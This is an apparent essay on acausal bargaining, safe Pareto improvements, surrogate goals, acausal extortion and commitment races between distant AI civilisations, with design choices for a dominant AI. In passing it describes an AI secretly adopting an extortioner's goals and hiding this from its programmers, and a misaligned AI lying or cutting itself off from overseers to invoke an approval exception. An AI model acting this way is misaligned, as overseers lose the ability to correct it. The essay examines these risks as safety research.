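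Involving an outsider makes SPIs possible in almost any game that is not purely competitive. Suppose two drivers play Chicken, in which each can dare or swerve. Their payoffs add up to −18 if both dare and to 6 otherwise. They agree to write down their moves in a token game and always to carry out an outcome with a total of 6. If both write "dare", they hand over the extra 24 units, leaving each with the original −9. Before playing, they sell the right to receive those 24 units. A buyer who expects each driver to dare one time in six sees a 1 in 36 chance of collecting and should be willing to pay up to 2/3 of a unit. The drivers share this price whatever happens. If the buyer pays the full amount and is right about the odds, the drivers' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

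The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use such commitments to make a crash more likely and so raise the price. The buyer must also have no influence over how the drivers play.

Letting the parties pay each other makes SPIs more common but tends to make it harder to agree on one. Any SPI that benefits both can then usually be adjusted to favour one at the other's expense, and they may end up bargaining over which version to adopt.

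## Testing whether those safeguards work between parties who never meet

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) changes how parties bargain, but a dominant AI has nobody within reach to bargain with, because no one in its region can compete for its resources or seriously harm it. A surrogate goal would then be a decoy for attackers who don't exist, and the AI might waste resources protecting it. DiGiovanni argues for SPIs as a way to prevent conflict between several powerful AIs, so that argument seems not to apply once a single AI has won.

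One reply is that the AI may not stay alone. Expanding civilisations that start close enough together could still meet, so an AI might control its surroundings for billions of years and then run into another. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes two AIs that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand beyond Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into all-out war.

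Once in contact, such AIs could exchange messages and inspect each other, so SPIs could work much as their inventors intended. But an AI may have to adopt surrogate goals before it makes any other bargaining commitments, and it may make those commitments before contact. This reply requires no acausal reasoning, but it holds only if civilisations are common enough to meet.

Another reply is that parties can bargain without meeting. A civilisation beyond the AI's reach can do things in its own region that are abhorrent by human values, and it can decide whether to do them based on what it predicts the AI will do. Kokotajlo worries that an AI with our values might get into fights "across the multiverse", and that we would then wish we had built a paperclip maximiser, presumably because threats against it would target paperclips rather than people.

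DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that being able to coordinate acausally doesn't obviously let parties avoid bargaining failure. In a collective action problem, such as the donation game, everyone prefers the same alternative and only needs a way to reach it, whereas in a bargaining problem there are several good outcomes and the parties want different ones. Becoming more capable doesn't obviously solve a bargaining problem, because the obstacle is another agent who is becoming more capable too. Each side may risk a war because it is confident that the other will back down, even if both later see the war as wasteful. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks people are too sure of it.

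The optimistic argument is more convincing for ECL than for acausal trade. In Treutlein's example, Alice and Bob lost only part of their gains when they used different bargaining rules, because each still helped the other. A catastrophe requires someone who will do harm if refused. Whether SPIs have any use at a distance therefore depends largely on whether distant threats make sense.

### Threatening someone who will never see it

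*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted to an online forum, describes acausal extortion as using a negative incentive to influence an agent that is modelling the extortioner. Suppose a distant civilisation wants the dominant AI to fill some of its galaxies with paperclips, and adopts a policy of creating suffering minds in its own region if the AI refuses. The civilisation has to predict whether the AI will refuse, and the AI has to predict that the policy exists.

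Only the civilisation spends resources on carrying out the threat, and the AI never sees the result. So the threat can influence the AI only through its model of the civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about a related attack in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment. He added that a distant mind would rather be believed than spend the resources.

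Some further conclusions seem to follow, though Yudkowsky does not draw them there. A civilisation has no reason to make a real threat unless the AI can tell it from an empty one, and in that case only a policy that the civilisation would really carry out can influence the AI. Since carrying out the threat doesn't affect anything the AI does, a civilisation that followed CDT would never do so. A real threat therefore requires an extortioner that reasons acausally and predicts the AI well, and an AI that predicts the extortioner well.

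People today probably can't meet that standard. *Is acausal extortion possible?* reports a common view that humans are safe from extortion by distant superintelligences because modelling one would take far more computing power than a human has. A dominant AI would not have this protection.

A dominant AI might also be harmed by an extortioner that does not exist. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models a paperclip maximiser and concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI adopts paperclips as its goal and hides the change from its programmers. If the AI gives in, the programmers lose whether or not the maximiser exists. Yudkowsky also worries that a hostile mind simulated in enough detail might escape from the simulation, and that simulated aliens might be able to suffer.

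Yudkowsky advises that any AI short of a "Sovereign", one that acts with full autonomy, should not think about distant superintelligences at all. This would also remove the motive for extortion, since nobody gains by threatening an AI that never considers the threat. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that if humans can imagine such scenarios, trying to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them is probably futile. Another commenter argued that an AI with so much computing power would have to judge its own robustness anyway, and that solving this problem would also address the threat from aliens.

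If a dominant AI followed the advice and never thought about distant civilisations, it would give up whatever it might gain by coordinating with them. It is also close to being the kind of AI that Yudkowsky exempts from the advice.

### Attacking beliefs instead of goals

In a related attack, a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of AIs like ours, so that our AI concludes it is probably in one of them. Our AI's goals may refer to the causes of its experiences, for instance to what its programmers really want. If it believes that a simulator causes everything it sees, the simulator can decide what those goals refer to. The simulations would use very few resources compared with what the simulator would gain by controlling everything our AI can reach.

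According to Arbital, we should expect the attack to succeed if the AI reasons about what causes its experiences, if it thinks that distant superintelligences reason acausally and care about what happens in its region, and if changes in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals.

Christiano regards a very confident belief in being simulated as a failure of learning. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was simulated would keep making wrong predictions, and after the hundredth failure it should learn to stop. Yudkowsky replies that the belief might be correct. If the distant mind really is running a million copies of the AI, a process that removes only false beliefs will leave this one in place.

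SPIs don't seem to help here. The attacker makes no demand, so there is no threat for a surrogate goal to attract and no failed bargain to renegotiate.

### Refusing every threat

The obvious defence against real threats is never to give in. An extortioner that predicts refusal has no reason to make a threat, because it can expect to use resources on it and get nothing.

A milder version of this policy, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two parties are dividing $10, an even split is fair, and one of them demands $6. If the other accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the first can expect slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split, so demanding more gains it nothing. The two still reach a deal most of the time.

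DiGiovanni objects that such policies prevent conflict only if the other side adapts to them. The target refuses to let its policy depend on the extortioner's, because otherwise the extortioner could exploit it. But the extortioner may reason the same way and make threats regardless of the target's policy, expecting targets to give in to a threat they cannot change. If both do this, the extortioner carries out the threat, and the target suffers the harm even though it was not exploited.

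UDT doesn't solve the problem either. Two updateless agents can each refuse to consider the other's demand, to avoid losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni points out that they are then playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each has reason not to swerve if it expected from the start that the other would.

DiGiovanni doubts that nearly all capable agents will settle on the same fair policy, though the problem would disappear if they did. Some may have to bargain before they are very capable. Two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation or which evidence they find most convincing. The best way to bargain also depends on the likely counterpart, so AIs with different experience may learn different methods. Distant civilisations are a particularly hard case because they have no experience of one another.

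Some asymmetries probably favour the refusers. Carrying out threats uses resources. Targets also share an interest in refusing. If their choices are correlated, each one that refuses has evidence that others are refusing too, which leaves extortioners with fewer victims. An AI that can imagine one extortioner can also imagine another that demands the opposite, and it can't satisfy both. But extortioners' choices may be correlated too, and an agent with little to lose might accept a poor gamble.

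Refusal also requires the AI to recognise a threat. If a civilisation creates suffering minds for its own reasons, offering it something to stop is an ordinary trade that could benefit both sides. An extortioner could imitate such a civilisation by building a successor that really wants to create suffering. The AI would reward extortion if it traded with that successor, but would miss genuine trades if it refused all such offers. Because the AI could not observe the civilisation, it would have to infer how the civilisation's goals arose.

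Refusing threats is probably still the best first defence. SPIs matter for the cases in which it fails.

### A decoy that the AI might throw away

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky considered a decoy much like a surrogate goal. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of something worse than everyone's death. An AI that contains V, a complete description of human values, can calculate the worst outcome according to V, which is the outcome an extortioner would threaten. If an error reversed the sign of V, the AI would pursue that outcome itself.

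To prevent this, designers might give the AI the goal

U = V + W,

where W makes one meaningless event worse than anything else. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. Extortioners would then threaten to make pieces of paper, and an AI with its sign reversed would fill the universe with them, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

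Yudkowsky thinks the AI would undo this. It would realise that nobody would write that number if its own goals did not mention it, so the surest way to prevent it would be to build a successor without W. Threats would then target what V disvalues again. The AI would still prefer this under U, because U ranks the pieces of paper below every horror in V.

A possible repair is to choose an event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would then not be enough to prevent it. Designers would have to weight W so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else. Even then, the AI might try to protect its surrogate goal with a second surrogate goal, and the second with a third.

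Yudkowsky prefers a different solution for early AIs, which is never to give them a full description of human values, and above all to leave out what people consider worse than death. If the sign of such an AI's goals were flipped, it would not aim for anything worse than paperclips. One reader objected that this AI would have no preference if it ever had to choose between extinction and something worse. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since values are mostly comparisons. The solution doesn't suit a dominant AI that pursues human values, because that AI has to know what suffering is to prevent it.

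### Racing without a clock

Kokotajlo's commitment races occur between agents that look only at future consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

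Civilisations with no shared clock can still race to commit themselves first. Relativity gives no absolute order to two events that cannot affect each other, so there may be no fact about which civilisation committed itself earlier in time. But Kokotajlo explains that "first" here depends on whether each agent, along its own timeline, commits itself before or after learning what the others have committed to. An agent can therefore lose to one that will not exist for another billion years, by working out what the later one will do and adapting to it.

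Commitment races reward agents for committing before they have thought much about anyone else, when they are most likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because agents are predicting each other's thoughts and cannot bluff. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and was later glad the resolution had not been binding. However, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

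*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist others' influence by not simulating them until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party confirms or withdraws it after seeing what the others have done. This could work between neighbours, but distant civilisations share no such period and can't see one another's actions.

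One participant in an online discussion of ECL suggested that commitment races make little sense under ECL alone. The participant did not explain why, but a likely reason is that nobody in ECL reacts to anyone else's particular commitment. In a race, one party binds itself so that the other will find out and give way, but under ECL the other party never finds out. A party that binds itself to a large demand learns only that similar agents have probably done the same, which is the outcome it wanted to avoid. Correlation therefore discourages racing, though the effect weakens as the correlation weakens and can disappear if the parties start to predict each other in detail.

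### Whether the conditions still hold

DiGiovanni and colleagues left to future work cases where players cannot read each other's code exactly or do not take part at all. Applying their conditions to civilisations that never meet is therefore an extrapolation, and most of the conclusions below are inferences.

An SPI requires credible commitments. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, each party bargains by credibly reporting its demands and what it would do if bargaining failed. Before that, it can open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Distant civilisations cannot send reports, and can learn about each other's commitments only by prediction. A commitment can still be credible to a distant party if a good predictor would expect the AI to make it and keep it. This favours simple commitments that many AIs in the same position would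 make. An unusual promise, however sincere, would probably go unnoticed. A dominant AI has an advantage because nobody within its reach can force it to break its word.

Each party must also verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. DiGiovanni gives the example of an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned AI called Clippy. They could agree on a procedure in which each makes a series of concessions that leave it worse off without benefiting the other, until they reach a deal that is better than war. But Clippy refuses to take part because it thinks Friendly might demand more once it knows that the procedure will prevent the worst kind of conflict. Friendly could promise not to, but to believe the promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Friendly had expected Clippy to refuse.

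In this respect a distant predictor might do better than a neighbour with a copy of Friendly's treaty. If it can simulate Friendly, it can run the simulation twice, once with each expectation, and compare the demands. But it would be hard for the predictor to know which program to simulate, since nobody can send it the code. Current systems provide little evidence about whether this is possible. A commenter on Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), a research note on language models, accepted that the models showed superrational tendencies, but said that acausal cooperation between different models would need additional and possibly quite advanced abilities.

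Surrogate goals may need less verification, but at a distance the other party has to guess the goal. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends a "meaningless" goal, and the more arbitrary a goal is, the harder it is to guess. An extortioner with access to the AI's code could look up the number in Yudkowsky's example, but a distant one would have to guess it. The designers could choose a goal that more civilisations would think of, but then somebody is more likely to care about it already.

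### When the choices are correlated

The formal model assumes that players choose their programs independently. Each player i has beliefs βᵢ about which program the other will use, and chooses its own program to maximise its expected payoff under those beliefs, which don't depend on its choice. An evidential reasoner with a correlated counterpart violates this assumption, because it treats each program it considers as evidence about what the other will submit. DiGiovanni intends to extend the results to agents who announce commitments first, or who react to the reasoning behind each other's commitments, but covering agents who are correlated without any contact would need a further extension.

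Correlation between the parties' decisions can make an SPI more worthwhile. An SPI usually needs both parties to take part, so an AI gains more by adopting one if that makes the other party more likely to adopt it too. Correlation also gives the AI a reason not to raise its demands, since raising them is evidence that the other party is raising its own.

But an SPI can weaken that second reason. Take the two AIs that can each demand 60 or 40 units and get −50 each if both demand 60. Suppose one of them thinks the other has a 5% chance of demanding 60 if it demands 40 itself, and a chance x of demanding 60 if it demands 60 itself. Demanding 40 is worth 49.5 on average, and demanding 60 is worth 60 − 110x. Demanding 40 is therefore better if x is more than about 9.5%, so an acausal influence of 5 percentage points is enough to restrain the AI.

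Now suppose an SPI replaces war with a contest that leaves each AI with 20. Demanding 60 is then worth 60 − 40x, so demanding 40 is better only if x is more than about 26%. The influence now has to exceed 21 points. If the influence is between 5 and 21 points, correlation prevents clashes without the SPI but not with it. The AI could avoid this by committing to the SPI and its old demands together. Correlation would then help it, because its choice would be evidence that similar AIs were doing the same.

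### Choosing the same safeguard and keeping the same demands

The parties must also choose the same SPI. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' method, a common rule picks one of the outcomes that both parties would accept. Both parties must use the same rule, but they have no conflict of interest over which one, because each could adjust the set of outcomes it accepts to get the same result under a different rule. Each program must also recognise that the other has the right form. Neighbours could settle all this in a short conversation, but distant civilisations would have to arrive at the same conventions independently, without even a shared way to write programs.

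Surrogate goals look more promising than renegotiation because renegotiation needs matching procedures on both sides. One party can adopt a surrogate goal alone, and the other only has to notice that the new target takes fewer resources to threaten.

The last condition is participation independence. In the formal model, this holds automatically when agents use renegotiation programs, because the agents choose independently and the programs keep their original demands. A dominant AI might satisfy it for the less reassuring reason that it can't tell whether a particular civilisation is taking part, so its demands can't depend on that.

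The AI could still demand more from everyone because it expects most of them to have adopted the SPI. In the same game without correlation, suppose there is a 20% chance that the other AI demands 60. Demanding 40 then has an expected value of 48, and demanding 60 has an expected value of 38 + 14s, where s is the chance that an opponent who also demands 60 has adopted the SPI. If s is more than about 71%, the AI should demand 60, but it then risks a real war with any opponent who has not adopted the SPI. Foreknowledge independence rules this out, so it is the more useful condition between parties who cannot observe each other.

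The results also assume that nobody bargains harder against an agent just because it uses SPIs. Neighbours could examine each other's programs before deciding how hard to bargain, but a distant civilisation may be able to predict only broad traits, such as whether an agent uses SPIs.

### A distant threat with and without a decoy

A worked example with invented civilisations and numbers can show how much depends on prediction. It applies DiGiovanni's account of surrogate threats to a case where the civilisations never meet.

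The Collectors live beyond a dominant AI's reach and want it to fill some of its galaxies with crystals. They would gain 10 units from this and the AI would lose 10, each side measuring in its own terms. If they predict that the AI will refuse, they will create suffering minds in their own region. They would lose 4 units by doing so, and the AI would lose 60. Suppose each side knows the other's policy, and the AI's policy is to give in half the time.

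The threat is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 to the Collectors, so they make it. The AI expects to lose 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35.

Suppose the AI now adopts a surrogate goal, so that it also dislikes huge glass spheres, which harm nobody. It gives in to a threat to build spheres just as often as to the original threat, and the Collectors would lose 3.9 by building them. If the Collectors can predict this, they will threaten to build spheres, because that threat is worth 3.05 to them. By its original values, the AI now expects to lose only 5, from giving in half the time.

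The AI could instead refuse every threat of either kind. If the Collectors respond to its policy, they stop making threats. If they have already bound themselves to threaten it anyway but are free to choose how, they will choose the spheres because that option takes fewer resources. The table gives the AI's expected loss, measured by its original values.

| The AI's policy | No surrogate goal | Surrogate goal that the Collectors can predict |
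|---|---|---|
| Gives in half the time | 35 | 5 |
| Never gives in, and the threats stop | 0 | 0 |
| Never gives in, but the threats continue | 60 | 0 |

Without a surrogate goal, refusing is better than giving in half the time if fewer than about 58% of extortioners would carry on regardless. With a surrogate goal, the AI loses nothing by refusing in either case. A surrogate goal can be useful even to an AI that never gives in, because it protects against extortioners who ignore the AI's policy. It doesn't protect against those who have committed specifically to creating suffering.

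All of this assumes that the Collectors know about the AI's goal concerning spheres. Without that goal, the AI would ignore a threat to build them. Let s be the probability the Collectors give to the AI having the goal, and k what they would lose by building the spheres. If an AI with the goal gives in half the time, threatening to build spheres is worth 5s − k(1 − s/2) to the Collectors, and they will switch to that threat only if this is more than 3. A smaller k would compensate them for the risk that the AI lacks the goal. The second column of the table shows how sure of the goal they would have to be. The last column shows how often the AI would have to give in for the threat to be worth making if they were certain of the goal.

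| Cost of the spheres to the Collectors | Certainty needed before they switch | Rate of giving in above which the threat pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 99% | 28% |
| 3 | 92% | 23% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 9% |

A decoy that takes only slightly fewer resources to carry out than the original threat works only against an almost perfect predictor. One that takes far fewer works against a worse predictor but can attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose the AI gives in 20% of the time. The Collectors would lose 1.2 on average by making the original threat, so they would leave the AI alone. If building the spheres used up only 2 of their resources, they would gain 0.4 on average by threatening to build them. They would make that threat, and the AI would lose 2 on average instead of nothing. An AI that never gives in avoids this problem because nobody gains by threatening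 it, however few resources the decoy takes.

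## Deciding what designers should fix before the AI takes control

A surrogate goal may protect an AI only if the AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, and an AI could start making those while people are still developing it. Designers therefore have to decide how much to settle in advance. They could build a compromise with distant civilisations' values into the AI, or give it a suitable decision theory and let it work out the rest. They could also leave all questions about distant civilisations to later reflection.

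### Building in a compromise

The most direct approach is to make the AI maximise Oesterheld's compromise utility function. Designers could approximate this by giving the AI a wider range of values than they hold themselves. Oesterheld thinks telling the AI how to find the right values would be more robust. The AI would search its model of the world for agents that cooperate superrationally, work out what they want and combine their goals. Oesterheld expects this to be about as hard as getting an AI to work out what humans want.

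The approach fails if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose designers accept Finnveden's rough estimate and give a random civilisation's values 0.45 times the weight of our own. The AI then discovers that its choices are correlated only with those of agents who share its values, so the weight should have been 0.18. It has no reason to lower the weight, because it cares about those civilisations for their own sake. Oesterheld concedes that if this kind of cooperation does not work at all, the outcome would be much worse than if the AI had only our values.

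Designers could help distant civilisations at less risk by making sure that an AI does nothing terrible if it goes wrong. Nearly all civilisations probably dislike war, suffering and early death, though they may disagree about which futures to create. Oesterheld considers this approach worth investigating, but unlikely to be among the best ways to cooperate.

### Building in a decision theory

Oesterheld sees several advantages in letting the AI work out the compromise itself. It could correct its designers' mistakes, and if it found that no other civilisations existed, it could stop spending resources on them. Designers would not have to write a decision theory into the code, but they would need to learn which design choices lead to which theory, because an AI's way of deciding may result from its architecture or training.

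Designers would still have to give the AI the right values. Oesterheld points out that even if every AI ends up maximising the same compromise, each AI's original values help to determine what that compromise is. With m equally powerful civilisations, each determines 1/m of the goals that all m AIs pursue, which adds up to as much influence as having one AI to itself. Designers who carelessly built a paperclip maximiser would move every AI in the compromise slightly towards paperclips. Oesterheld is not certain of this, because the AIs might give extra weight to the species that built them.

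A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which decision theory to build in. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, writes in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that several people have worked for a while on fully solving decision theory, without success. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai doubts that UDT is on the right track. Philosophers used to see one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT, but work on UDT has exposed many more.

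Dai worries more that an AI will make a subtle mistake than that it will choose an obviously bad theory. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. Dai has therefore suggested that a very capable AI should do almost nothing except philosophy until it has worked out how to act.

### Leaving it to later reflection

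Finnveden would defer most questions about what humanity should eventually do, because future people and AIs will know far more about which values exist elsewhere and will be the ones deciding how to use the universe. Meanwhile, we can try to make humanity more likely to become a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation.

This plan works only if someone can do the philosophy later. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AIs could make progress quickly, and they can probably imitate whatever enables humans to know things about philosophy. An improved version of today's models could not answer every question, but it might still make decisions wisely and reflectively.

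People might not recognise good philosophy. A Forethought podcast episode discusses whether we could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any human, and whether rejecting answers that seem weird to us could lock in something mediocre. Most people would find acausal coordination weird, so if designers trained an AI to give moral answers that people approve of, they might train it to dismiss the idea before anyone had examined it properly.

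Designers also cannot leave everything open, because an AI has some way of making decisions from the start. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argue that an AI that starts with a bad one may never correct it. Designers who defer should therefore at least check what the AI already believes about decision theory.

### Values that invite trade

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes a fallback in case designers cannot work out in time how to give an AI human values. The "Hail Mary", named after a long, desperate pass in American football, is to give the AI the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences that may exist in the multiverse. If some of them have values close to ours, the result could be much better than if the AI filled the universe with something arbitrary, such as paperclips.

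In one version, the AI imagines an alien superintelligence receiving a message that describes our situation and requests a program to run. The AI predicts the reply and runs the program in it. Nobody actually sends a message, but designers would have to specify how the AI finds alien superintelligences in its model of the world and what counts as a reply.

Value porosity works by acausal trade instead. A porous value concerns what happens across a huge volume but needs very little room in any one place. For example, designers could make the AI want every other superintelligence to build a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file. The others would build cookies in return for influence over what the AI does. They might use that influence to have the AI help the people on Earth, whom they know too little about to help in any other way.

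Bostrom combines this wish with the AI's main goal as follows:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂, when U₁ is not negative.

U₁ measures success at the main goal, and U₂ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that build a cookie. The number γ sets how much cookies matter. The tiny term εU₂ gives cookies some value in the AI's utility even when U₁ is zero.

Suppose the designers fail and the AI's main goal is to make paperclips. It controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. A trade that persuaded 1% of alien superintelligences to build cookies would increase U by 0.1%, so the AI would give up to 100 million galaxies for it. Suppose the aliens capture 1% of this, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence within that group. About 100 galaxies would then go to humans. Bostrom has the AI giving up as many as a billion galaxies and humans getting a thousand,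 which is ten times what the formula implies, but even 100 galaxies would be a great deal for humans if they would otherwise lose everything.

An AI that already pursued human values would have less to gain. With the same γ, it would sacrifice up to an eleventh of what it could achieve by those values to persuade every alien superintelligence to build a cookie. Designers might accept this loss to protect against having specified the values wrongly.

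The scheme could encourage alien AIs to behave badly. If influence depends on the fraction of superintelligences that build cookies, an alien AI can gain more influence by copying itself. Bostrom would therefore count only AIs that arose independently, but an alien AI would then gain by preventing others from arising.

Trade could also produce little benefit. If a vast number of AIs build cookies, each one's share of influence may shrink until it is worth no more than the resources used to make its cookie. Bostrom suggests counting only the nearest few AIs. Our AI might also notice that other AIs have already traded for the same kind of cookie, and refuse to offer anything for its own. To prevent this, designers could require that the cookie be made specifically for our AI, but they would have to define what the aliens would have built if our AI had wanted something else.

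The plan relies on acausal trade being mostly cooperative, and it gives influence to whoever trades, however cruel. It would be safest as a small addition to an AI's goals. Oesterheld likewise recommends values that make compromise easy, but mainly as a backup.

### Commitments and knowledge that come too soon

Deferral works only if nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime. Finnveden warns that people who think they are in a commitment race may make unwise commitments.

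Even a commitment that seems to allow for second thoughts can be too rigid. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as having more time to think but the same method of assigning probabilities. If the AI later decides that this method is mistaken, it is still bound to use it. A looser definition would avoid this, but distant parties would then find the AI harder to predict and have less reason to rely on it.

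The AI could also learn too much too early. Finnveden notes that under every decision theory formalised so far, new information can harm the agent. Under EDT, research into what distant civilisations have decided could have the same effect as the postal worker in Oesterheld's example. Oesterheld adds that even investigating whether a compromise benefits you can be harmful if you have not yet committed to it, because you may learn that you are one of those who would do better without it.

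The AI could protect itself by resolving to be updateless, but that resolution is also a commitment. The AI therefore risks either committing before it knows enough or learning too much before it commits. It could reduce both risks by studying decision theory and bargaining in general first, and studying the choices of particular civilisations last.

Finnveden suggests it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. It would be hard to keep the general ideas from them, since current models already answer nearly all of DTBench's factual questions correctly. Designers could more easily tell an AI not to model particular distant agents in detail, and it could still help with research on the theory.

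### A safety rule that blocks a safeguard

DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort from us. The worry is that early AIs or their developers will make this impossible by mistake.

In one example, developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a reasonable precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it cannot possibly check with humans, and says this exception would add very little risk of misalignment.

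However, the exception weakens human control when nobody can correct a mistake. The AI would judge for itself whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether people were out of reach. A misaligned AI could lie about either, and might cut itself off from its overseers so that the exception applied. A well-meaning AI might give its surrogate goal so much weight that it neglected everything else.

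A dominant AI could also end up using this emergency exception far more often than its designers intended. At an outpost with no people on it and too far away to signal home, the AI could never ask for approval. If it expanded fast enough, the exception would apply across most of its territory.

Designers could avoid much of this by choosing a surrogate goal themselves and deciding in advance how strongly the AI should care about it. If they added it from the start, it would also come before any other commitments. Or they could use a method that does not change the AI's values, such as renegotiation. DiGiovanni points out that an agent can also respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones without broadly changing what it wants. Designers could approve either method in advance while keeping the ban on changing values.

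Waiting could also rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni notes that if SPIs prove harder to arrange once one party has committed, an AI that moves second may have missed its chance. Designers who want to keep the option open may therefore need to decide on an SPI early, even if they postpone everything else.

### Deals that cannot wait

Some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future, just as nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that delaying every important decision would rule out such agreements.

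Its main example is a deal between the United States and China before either has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning one, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because √(10,000 × 1) = 100. An agreement to share would guarantee each side 5,000.

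As one side pulls ahead, the benefit of agreeing shrinks. Once that side's chance of winning is above about 92%, it will refuse an even split. If the two sides agreed in time and the agreement held, neither would control everything, so a single dominant AI might never arise.

Forethought also considers bets on philosophical questions. Someone who would value resources much more if there are moral facts could agree to receive more in that case and less otherwise. A similar deal might help people who disagree about distant civilisations. Those with universe-wide values could receive a larger share of the AI's region if later research supported acausal coordination, and those with local values could receive more if it did not. Both groups could benefit without having to settle the question now.

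The parties to these deals can talk to each other. Distant civilisations, like Oesterheld's owners of cake machines, could have a similar reason to commit early, but they could not sign an agreement, and each would have to trust its prediction of the others.

The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests protections such as requiring people to show that they understand a deal and limiting how much they can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future resources. Agreements could also expire or be open to review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was after 30 years.

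A later AI could cancel deals made through poor reasoning, but it would have to distinguish poor reasoning from bad luck. If a party could cancel whenever it lost, nobody would have reason to deal with it. Likewise, a distant civilisation would not do its part if it predicted that the AI would cancel.

Forethought thinks power-sharing between great powers is the most promising kind of early deal, though the hardest to achieve. For other kinds, it favours allowing the safest first. This is compatible with deferring most decisions if early commitments are small enough for the AI to survive a mistake.

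### Testing models for rash commitments

DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend or make irreversible commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them. Other tests would check whether a model suggests an SPI when one is clearly advisable, whether it understands what an SPI is, and whether it is overconfident about questions that experts dispute. A model could also fail by making a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information, even though it has the time and tools.

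The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. Later tests might use simulated worlds such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers would also check whether simply giving a model material about SPIs improves its behaviour.

This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* announces a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make commitments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out next steps and a rough standard for which behaviour is unambiguously bad.

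DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from today's. Training models to avoid these failures could also have large and harmful side effects, so the agenda targets narrow mistakes rather than a model's general style of bargaining.

### A checklist for designers

| Choice | What favours it | Sign that it is going wrong |
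|---|---|---|
| Build in a compromise | Strong evidence that distant civilisations cooperate, and good knowledge of what they want | The AI keeps serving their values after concluding that nobody does the same in return |
| Build in a decision theory | The AI can correct its designers' mistakes about who exists | The AI judges other theories only by the one it started with |
| Leave it to later reflection | People and AIs will know more later | The AI makes irreversible choices before anyone has done the reflecting |
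| Add a porous value | It gives some protection if designers fail to instil human values | The AI expects others to copy themselves to gain influence over it |
| Limit early study of distant agents | The AI keeps its influence and is harder to threaten | The AI models particular agents before it has a policy for dealing with them |
| Allow a surrogate goal without new approval | SPIs remain possible when nobody is left to ask | The AI decides for itself that people are out of reach, or uses the exception routinely |
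| Make some deals early | Both sides gain only while the outcome is uncertain | The stakes have no limit, or a party can cancel whenever it loses |
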